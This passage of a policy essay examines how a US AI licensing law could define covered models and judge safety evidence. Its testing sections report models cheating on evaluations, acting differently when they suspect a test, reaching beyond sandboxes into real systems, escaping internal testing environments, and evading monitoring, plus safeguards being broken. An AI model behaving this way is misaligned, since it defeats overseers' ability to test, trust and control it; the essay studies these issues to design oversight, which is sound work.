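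Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those count in the estimate, so a model's advertised size can make its training compute look larger than it is. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as the smaller model.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues for using a training compute threshold to decide which systems need a license. Models of the same type tend to be more capable when trained with more compute, and officials can define and measure compute fairly easily. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

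The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Under S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, the threshold alone determines which models are covered. The European approach seems better suited to such a rough measure because officials can correct obvious mistakes, but it works only if they have another way to judge the model.

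The tenfold gap between the two lines is also smaller than it looks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

Governments have mostly had to rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent way to verify them. Cloud companies keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise it. But each company sees only its own records. If a developer owns its chips or splits a training run among several providers, no outsider may know the total.

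A low threshold would be harder to enforce because smaller training runs are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. In the same time, 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ in an ordinary-looking building. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips have no known owner. An American company with investors and employees is unlikely to train in secret, so secret training is a more serious problem for a treaty than for a domestic license.

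Honest developers would still disagree about which computing to count toward a threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale University list some of the unclear cases: computing used by another model to write the training data, work repeated after a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, learning that continues after a model's release, and computing used by an earlier, covered model that discovered the new model's efficient design. They expect developers to exploit such ambiguities to stay just below a threshold, and regulators to waste effort investigating them. Both seem likely, but only for models near the threshold, because a model at five times the threshold is covered on almost any count.

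### Getting high ability below the line

A more basic problem is that a developer can obtain a very capable model without a very large training run. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways, which the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos had identified:

- Fine-tune a smaller model that somebody has already trained, for instance on thousands of solved hacking exercises.
- Build a new model from components of existing ones, which saves the cost of teaching those components again.
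- Expand a trained model by adding parameters, and continue training from there instead of starting over.
- Leave the model as it is and spend more computation each time it runs, by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times.

Congress could deal with much of this by requiring developers to count the compute used to produce everything that went into a model, as the FRONTIER Act does for fine-tuning. Developers would then need reliable figures for each input, but a company that builds on someone else's published model may have only the publisher's estimate, or no figure at all.

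Adding up training compute does not count the extra computation a model uses at run time, and the European and American thresholds leave this out entirely. Ansari writes that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples many answers.

A separate limit on run-time computation would be hard to set. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a hacker has the 100-billion-parameter model attempt a break-in 1,000 times, writing 100,000 tokens each time. That takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, 300,000 times fewer than training the model took. An ordinary business could easily use as many summarizing its documents, so the amount alone would not identify the hacker.

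In September 2024, OpenAI showed how quickly reasoning models could undermine a compute test. It released o1, which reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Later that month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which used that number as a threshold.

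### Capability

A capability threshold directly targets the abilities that worry lawmakers. A statute might require a license for any model that can complete a cyberattack on a defended network by itself, whatever its size. This would cover a small specialist model that a compute threshold would miss, and exempt a very large model that is good only at predicting the weather.

The difficulty is circular because a regulator has to test a model to learn whether the law covers it, but may have no right to test one outside its scope. If developers do the testing, those that look hardest for dangerous abilities are the most likely to find that they need a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives "quite perverse", since the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers. They add that a dangerous ability would probably emerge during training, when it is hardest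 to measure.

Congress could avoid this circularity by separating the requirement to undergo testing from the requirement to hold a license. Developers would submit every model above a modest compute or spending threshold for testing, and the results would determine whether it needed approval. They would know well in advance that a model would be tested, but not what the results would be. Officials could also presume that a new model has every dangerous ability of the developer's last one, so only its new abilities would be in doubt.

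Regulators would still have to decide what to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable AI agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might fall below a threshold on its own, but the agent could query the weaker model. Dozens of small models working in parallel raise the same difficulty. A statute could cover systems as well as individual models, but there are far more possible combinations than anyone can test.

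The law could also define capability relative to the most advanced models, as the EU's AI Act does for "high-impact capabilities," according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Such a definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it can stop covering a model that is still dangerous once competitors release better ones. Comparing general ability would also miss a dangerous specialized model that does badly on most tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, where meeting any one of them would be enough.

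### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure that falls somewhere between compute and capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He wanted perplexity to inform shared safety standards, under which companies would commit to limits based on it and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Companies would agree to these limits among themselves, but a statute could also use perplexity to decide which models need a license.

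Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict the next token during pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives each possible token a probability, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers usually report the average negative logarithm of that probability, called log-perplexity or loss, so a lower number is better.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the average (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be about 50 percent.

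A perplexity test would fix a weakness of compute thresholds. If Tarn found a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the model might drop below a compute threshold, but its loss would stay the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who made a similar point, noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Officials could also measure loss partway through training by running a saved copy of the model on text they had kept secret.

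Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trying problems and receiving rewards for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall ability.

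Another comparison is worse for the proposal, because a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but an ability score of only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

Kaplan also thought a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises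 contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of the problems, including advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing laboratories. Models that divide text into tokens differently, or learn from different data, get different scores for reasons unrelated to ability. An official also can't infer what a model can do from a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

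Larsen and colleagues concluded that a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development. As a coverage test, perplexity makes most sense as one of several measures. Gaming would be a bigger problem for a licensing law than for a voluntary agreement, because the law would also apply to companies that never wanted a limit. Kaplan would add measures of overall ability after training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much a model speeds up AI research. Officials would have to test a trained model to get any of these measures, which brings back the circularity of a capability threshold.

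The main source of AI progress changed twice in about three years, which is a good reason not to write a single stage of training into a statute. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that progress through larger pretraining runs was ending. Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph supports this up to late 2025, since pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pretraining then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

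### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these arguments by regulating companies based on their spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A company knows its budget before it knows what its next model can do, and an accountant can check the budget.

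They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators watch the whole bank because bad management can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug company's pill stays the same after it ships. AI developers look more like banks because they keep changing and running their models after release. An entity-based law could also address dangers that don't come from the models themselves, such as a careless company letting a foreign government steal a new training method or failing to notice a saboteur on its staff.

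The test is also likely to go out of date more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count roughly five to ten American companies at the frontier and expect that group to change much less quickly than its models. Startups would stay outside the law, and officials could concentrate on a few companies.

A developer might try to avoid licensing by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue persuasively that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. A developer could more simply stay under the threshold in their sample text by spending $900 million a year. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by counting three years of spending together, although it applies only to developers that also have high revenue.

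The spending test misses dangerous models from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for that case. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, since those companies would create the newest dangers. This seems right, but it leaves open how soon dangerous abilities will spread. The spending test becomes less useful as it gets cheaper to train a model that can hack or help make a weapon.

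Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on licensing. Their test works well for a charter covering the whole company. But if a covered company needs approval for each release, the law must still define what counts as a new model, which was one of the difficulties they hoped to avoid. They suggest regular disclosures, with an extra one before any decision likely to bring a big jump in ability or danger. A licensing law could require approval for the same decisions, but the company would often be the first to judge whether a decision qualified.

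### Use and official designation

A use test depends on what people do with a model. The customer usually knows the intended use in advance, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how broadly such a test can apply. The bill covered AI decisions that could have a material effect on a person's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services, and its definition of a decision included small intermediate choices. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write a risk assessment, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. If a licensing law used the same definition, the licensing body would have to rule on millions of harmless uses.

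A licensing test based on how a model is used misses dangers that come from the model itself, such as deceiving its users, which a customer cannot easily detect. Like the use-based rules that IBM and the Electronic Frontier Foundation favored in 2023, this test works better for hiring or lending than for criminal uses.

The remaining option is to let an official designate models one by one, as the NSA director does under the June 2026 executive order and Lutnick did with Mythos and Fable. The official can consider everything about a model, including facts the law's drafters did not anticipate. But developers cannot tell for themselves whether a model will be designated. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Designation also depends on officials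 hearing about a model in time. It works better as a supplement to a published threshold, with a short list of reasons for adding a model and a deadline for doing so.

### Four systems under five tests

Suppose there are five licensing laws. One covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and another covers models that can complete a cyberattack by themselves. A third covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A fourth requires a license to use AI in running a hospital or a power grid, and the fifth covers whatever the Commerce Secretary designates. The four systems in this table are invented.

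| System | Compute | Capability | Company | Use | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large public model:** 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations; developer spends $8 billion a year | Covered | Unknown until someone tests it | Covered | Only in hospitals and power grids | Likely if officials are worried, since they know about it |
| **Small hacking specialist:** 6 × 10²⁴ operations; developer spends $30 million a year | Not covered | Covered, but someone has to test it to know | Not covered | Not covered | Only if someone alerts officials |
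| **Internal research model:** 3 × 10²⁶ operations; developer spends $5 billion a year and never releases it | Covered, if the law applies before release | Unknown unless the developer tests it or gives access | Covered | Not covered | Only if officials learn that it exists |
| **Foreign open-weight model:** 4 × 10²⁵ operations; developer spends $2 billion a year abroad | Not covered | Unknown; outsiders can test it only after publication | Covered on paper | Only in American hospitals and power grids | Possible, but nobody can recall the copies |

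A small, specialized model is the hardest kind for a domestic law to cover. It falls far below the compute and spending thresholds, and lowering either one enough to include it would also bring in a huge number of harmless developers. A capability test covers it in principle, but someone has to suspect the model before testing it. Congress could require developers to report any model they have deliberately trained to hack or to design pathogens, whatever its size. Developers would know their purpose beforehand, but the rule would miss a model that picked up the ability by accident.

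Combining tests helps only if the drafters choose correctly between "or" and "and". A law that covers models above 10²⁶ operations *or* from developers that spend over $1 billion would include three of the four systems, at least on paper. Requiring both would leave only the two large American ones. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act used "and" even for its basic duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a developer needed both more than $50 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold, while state laws applied the revenue condition only to large developers. The July bill dropped the revenue condition for the lowest tier.

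Using "or" catches more models, both dangerous and harmless. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically skilled officials grant exemptions quickly, which would reduce the burden. Officials would need enough information to judge a model harmless, but that should not take long for a weather model.

### Internal, open-weight and foreign models

Whether a law covers the internal research model depends on which activities require a license. S. 2938 defines deployment to exclude internal use, so if a law required a license only for deployment in that sense, a company could use the model internally for years without applying. The Cato Institute refers to recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' testing environments, so a model can affect outsiders before release. Congress could instead require permission before a covered model does real work inside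 the company, but not before ordinary laboratory tests. Companies would then dispute when testing ends and work begins. If the law limited how long or how widely staff could use an unlicensed model, inspectors could at least check whether a company had exceeded the limit.

A law can cover internal use without making clear what the developer has to do. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out what its obligations mean while such a system is running. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have set up a confidential way for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. Reporting is easier to legislate than a license for internal use, because officials do not have to decide in advance which uses are acceptable.

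When a model's weights are public, it may be unclear who needs the license. Suppose the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model is public and a student fine-tunes it on a laptop. If the law adds up all the compute, the student has made a covered model and needs a license. If it counts only the student's own compute, a company could publish a nearly finished model and leave the dangerous last step to others. The law could count all the compute but exempt anyone whose own contribution is below a fixed amount. It could also require the original developer to show what happens when people fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. This would put the main burden on the developer, which can still decide not to publish.

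A foreign developer can publish a model without doing business in the United States. Congress could regulate the American cloud companies that host it and the businesses that sell services built on it, but not a person who downloads a copy from a foreign website. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, reported no known outside testing of Chinese systems before their release. A license on American open-weight models could push users toward foreign ones that no American official has examined. That risk supports regulating hosting companies as well as developers, but it also weakens the case for any strict domestic rule if foreign models are nearly as capable.

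### Updating the coverage test

Any numerical threshold that Congress writes into a statute in 2026 will probably be wrong within a few years. The usual remedy is to let an agency change it by rule. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have required CAISI's director to recommend changes to key definitions every year from 2028. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary write rules, including rules on when a modification to a model counts as substantial. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds itself. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous abilities, in consultation with industry, and update it over time. Consulting companies would draw on their expertise, but it would also give them a say in whether the law covers them.

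An American agency's rule on which AI systems need a license might not survive in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) discusses two relevant changes in the law. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. If a statute covered "frontier models" without saying who may define them, and an agency extended the term to hundreds of small companies, a court might well strike down the rule. The rule would be much more likely to survive if the statute let the agency set a compute threshold between, say, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations and listed the reasons for moving it. Small companies would also know the lowest threshold the agency could set.

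Congress could keep the power to decide which AI systems need a license, as S. 2938 does, so that no agency could expand its own authority. But if frontier training runs keep doubling in size every six months, they will grow sixteenfold during a two-year Congress. Lawmakers might not act until after a disaster, and a company that benefited from an outdated threshold could keep it in place by persuading just enough senators to block a vote.

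A formula could adjust the threshold automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The law would then stay focused on the leading companies without anyone having to act. But the formula could exempt models that are still dangerous. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ operations and grew with the frontier would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. A new model trained with 10²⁷ operations would then be exempt, even if it were more capable than everything the law had originally covered. The formula would also depend on developers reporting their largest runs honestly.

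A scheduled review is safer, because a person has to look at the evidence before the number changes. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires an annual reassessment. But officials miss deadlines, so a licensing statute has to say what happens when a review is late. If the old definition stays in force, officials have little reason to hurry, but if the definition expires, an administration that opposed licensing could end it by not finishing the review.

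## What a licensing body would need to know to grant or refuse

Suppose the law covers Tarn's model, and Tarn has applied for a license to sell access from March 1. An official must decide whether the model is safe enough. The official can test what the model can do, try to break its safeguards, read Tarn's safety plans, and study what happens once people use it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

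Officials learn most from a test for a dangerous ability when the model succeeds. If Tarn's model breaks into a copy of a hospital network, they know it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, points out that performance increasingly depends on the software built around a model, so testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. A customer may find a better setup after the testing ends.

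A model's success on a test can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to catch cheating in its tests and treats its count as a minimum, since the monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to pass, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems.

Realistic tests reveal more but carry risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual hacking safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests. This is safer,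 but a test without internet access might never have revealed the behavior.

Trying to break a model's safeguards shows how much work an attacker would need to do. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A license could require safeguards to withstand a skilled team for, say, 200 hours, although once an attacker publishes a method, others may need no time at all.

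Refusals in a test are also weak evidence of how a model will respond to slightly different requests. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to a harmful request's format, with no change in meaning, switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

Officials can review Tarn's safety plans before the model exists. The plans can show who has authority to stop a release and how Tarn protects the weights, but not whether the precautions work. Officials also need a way to check that Tarn is telling the truth. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the first level, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper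 recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, where auditors would see more confidential records and rely less on the company's word.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. The revised FRONTIER Act would change that for the largest developers by having the government assign their assessors.

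Monitoring after release provides evidence about real customers and real attackers, but only after they have the model. It works well for harms that start small and recur, such as a fraud that hundreds of people attempt, but is of little use against a single catastrophic attack. It also requires that people or other AI systems can follow what a model is doing. In December 2026, AISI reported that this was getting harder, and the technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than expected.

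### Two kinds of mistake

Some decisions will be wrong, however good the evidence is. Suppose developers apply for licenses for 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the 190 safe ones. If officials refuse every model the test flags, they stop 8 dangerous models, miss 2, and refuse 19 safe ones.

Dangerous models are rare in this example, so only 8 of the 27 refusals, about 30 percent, are correct. If 100 of the 200 models were dangerous, the same test would stop 80 and wrongly refuse 10, so 89 percent of refusals would be correct. Officials won't know how many of the applicants are dangerous, so they can't use the test's accuracy alone to work out how far to trust a refusal.

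They can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing the passing score. This table uses invented results for the original 200 models.

| Test | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Original | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 38 |

Moving from the lenient test to the original one stops three more dangerous models and refuses 15 more safe ones, or five for each dangerous model stopped. Moving from the original test to the strict one stops only one more dangerous model and refuses another 19 safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing the dangerous model would do more harm than refusing all 19 safe ones. It clearly would if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not if the danger were a lot of convincing spam.

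A better test could reduce both errors, but with any given test somebody has to decide which error to risk more often. If the statute doesn't say which matters more, officials will decide. The public may blame them for a disaster but will rarely hear about a useful product they refused, which gives them a reason to refuse. A president who wants faster releases may push them to approve. Congress could settle much of this by assigning the burden of proof, which determines whether a license is granted when the evidence is inconclusive.

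The 80 percent is also invented, and a real licensing body would have to measure its own rate. Researchers could hide dangerous abilities in some models and count how many the testers find. That would be a useful check, although a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged by accident.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

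The 96 percent does not measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer, using tools that read a model's internal activity and another AI model to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that it had done so in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. An official would need to know both to correct a test result.

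*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model cheats less when told it is being tested. Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison, and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognized could understate how often it cheats by a factor of almost five.

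Suppose that, among the 200 models, half of the dangerous ones the test would have caught recognize it and behave well. The test now stops 4 and misses 6, while total refusals fall only from 27 to 23. To officials, that drop would look like a slightly safer group of applicants. A second test would not help much if the same models recognized it too.

A model's ability to recognize a test is a bigger problem when testing what it chooses to do than when testing what it can do. If Tarn's model tries its hardest to attack a practice network, officials learn about its skill whether or not it knows the network is fake. It could fail on purpose, but a tester can make that harder by training it further on similar tasks. It is harder for officials to find out whether a model would sabotage its developer, because that depends on what the model thinks is at stake. The Institute for Security and Technology's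 *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an early version of Mythos suspected a test most often in scenarios such as resisting shutdown, where an honest answer matters most.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of how Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but it declined to draw conclusions because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments. A licensing law should allow for inconclusive results, because an official who has to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" will have to misreport some of them.

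Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to detect awareness that it doesn't put into words. They could then also try to suppress that awareness and see whether the model's behavior changes. Without such access, Apollo warns, governments may soon be unable to verify developers' claims about loss of control.

### How safe is safe enough

Even with perfect evidence, the official would need a standard to compare it with. Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reviewed the main approaches in the European Union, China and the United States and found that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Aviation standards do define it, requiring that a critical function such as flight control have no more than a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failing per hour of operation.

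Borrowing the aviation limit would not be enough, because a standard has to specify the harm as well as the rate. If 100 million people each used an AI service for an hour a day, it would reach a billion hours in 10 days, so the limit would allow about 36 failures a year. That would be far too lax if a failure meant a pandemic, and far too strict if it meant a wrong recipe.

Levy and Perl would separate the political decision from the technical one. A public authority would first set a maximum failure rate and the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers would then make many small random changes to the system's inputs, measure how close each comes to causing an error, and use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 percent of the true figure.

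The procedure's worked example is an automatic braking system. It is much less suitable for Tarn's model because it treats failures as random accidents and excludes deliberate attacks, while the hospital problem is entirely about attackers. For AI licensing, it still makes sense to separate testing from the decision about how much danger the public should accept, because testers are no better qualified than anyone else to make that decision.

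When developers have no numbers for risk, they describe it in words. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary called the alignment risk "low" while a later section called it "very low". The corrected summary says "very low". In its later report on the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests. An official who had licensed Mythos 5 in June because its risk was rated "very low" could not have told whether "low" was a reason to suspend the license.

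Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's assessments of whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold as "a function of vibes", and asks what higher score on the biological tests would have triggered the next threshold. Mowshowitz also thinks the approach mostly produces good decisions. Expert judgment may be enough for a company deciding about its own product, but a licensing body needs a standard that applicants and courts can read.

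Congress could set a more specific standard than "safe" without inventing a probability. It could require evidence that a person with no training in hacking, given the model and a month, could not shut down a hospital. Testers could check this with volunteers and a copy of a hospital network. The tests would still miss some dangers, but everyone would know what the testers were looking for.

### What CAISI has to work with

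CAISI is the federal office closest to doing this work now. This fall it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISSI has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the director before that lasted days.

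NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes its teams as small. IFP puts the annual cost of a technical employee, including overhead, at about $350,000, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if the office spent money on nothing else. Hiring more people would be difficult even with more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector.

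| Source | Annual budget for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million |
| H.R. 9363, a pending House bill | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its assigned tasks | $84 million |
| Rep. Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | About $100 million |

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a wider range of costs for an enlarged CAISI, $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up, partly because it would need its own high-security computers. IFP's figures cover testing, monitoring, standards and advice. A licensing body would also need inspectors, and lawyers to defend its refusals.

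The workload could be heavy even under a narrow law. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. If five developers each released models at that pace, they would submit about 30 applications a year. CAISI's whole budget would come to about $333,000 per application, less than the cost of one technical employee for a year.

CAISI can get outside help with some of the work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Sharing tests takes less work than having every agency write its own, but it becomes harder when CAISI doesn't publish its findings. In June, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing them (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI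 Letter*, 2026). By November it had stopped, which keeps outside researchers from checking the unpublished results for mistakes.

Congress could solve the problem of access with much less spending than the problem of money, because under a licensing law a developer that refused access would get no license. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from NIST, describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, so a developer can decline a test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though AISI did get an early version of Mythos 5.2.

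### Conditional, staged and revocable licenses

Supporters of licensing can reply that officials don't need certainty at the start. They could license Tarn for limited use, learn from the results, and then expand or withdraw permission. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for shifting the main safety effort from a single test before release to staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization.

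Tarn's license might first allow sales to 20 companies that make or run hospital software, while Tarn records how they use the model. After a month without serious misuse, and once those companies had fixed the worst flaws, Tarn could sell to other vetted customers before finally releasing the model to the public.

Licensing in stages reduces the harm done when a test wrongly flags a safe model. In the example of the 200 models, the test flagged 19 safe ones. If officials gave every flagged model a limited license instead of refusing it, the developers of those 19 would lose some time and sales but could still reach the public. Officials could then justify a stricter test. The 8 dangerous models would also reach a few customers, so this works only if those customers are trustworthy and limiting use can contain the danger.

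The early stages may also look safe only because of who takes part. Twenty carefully chosen companies are unlikely to include anyone who wants to attack a hospital, so a month without incidents is weak evidence that the public release will be safe. Officials could deal with this by paying skilled attackers to take part in each stage.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their models and the software around them. It recommends that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A license could work the same way, and it should name the events that suspend it, such as a published method for defeating Tarn's safeguards. Otherwise, officials would have to make a new case for each suspension, probably while Tarn's customers complained that they depended on the model.

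### Weights that nobody can recall

This reply works for a model on Tarn's own servers but is much weaker if Tarn wants to publish the weights. Officials could still require a period of hosted access first, and would learn something about the model's abilities and how people misuse it. But they would see the model only with Tarn's safeguards and monitoring in place.

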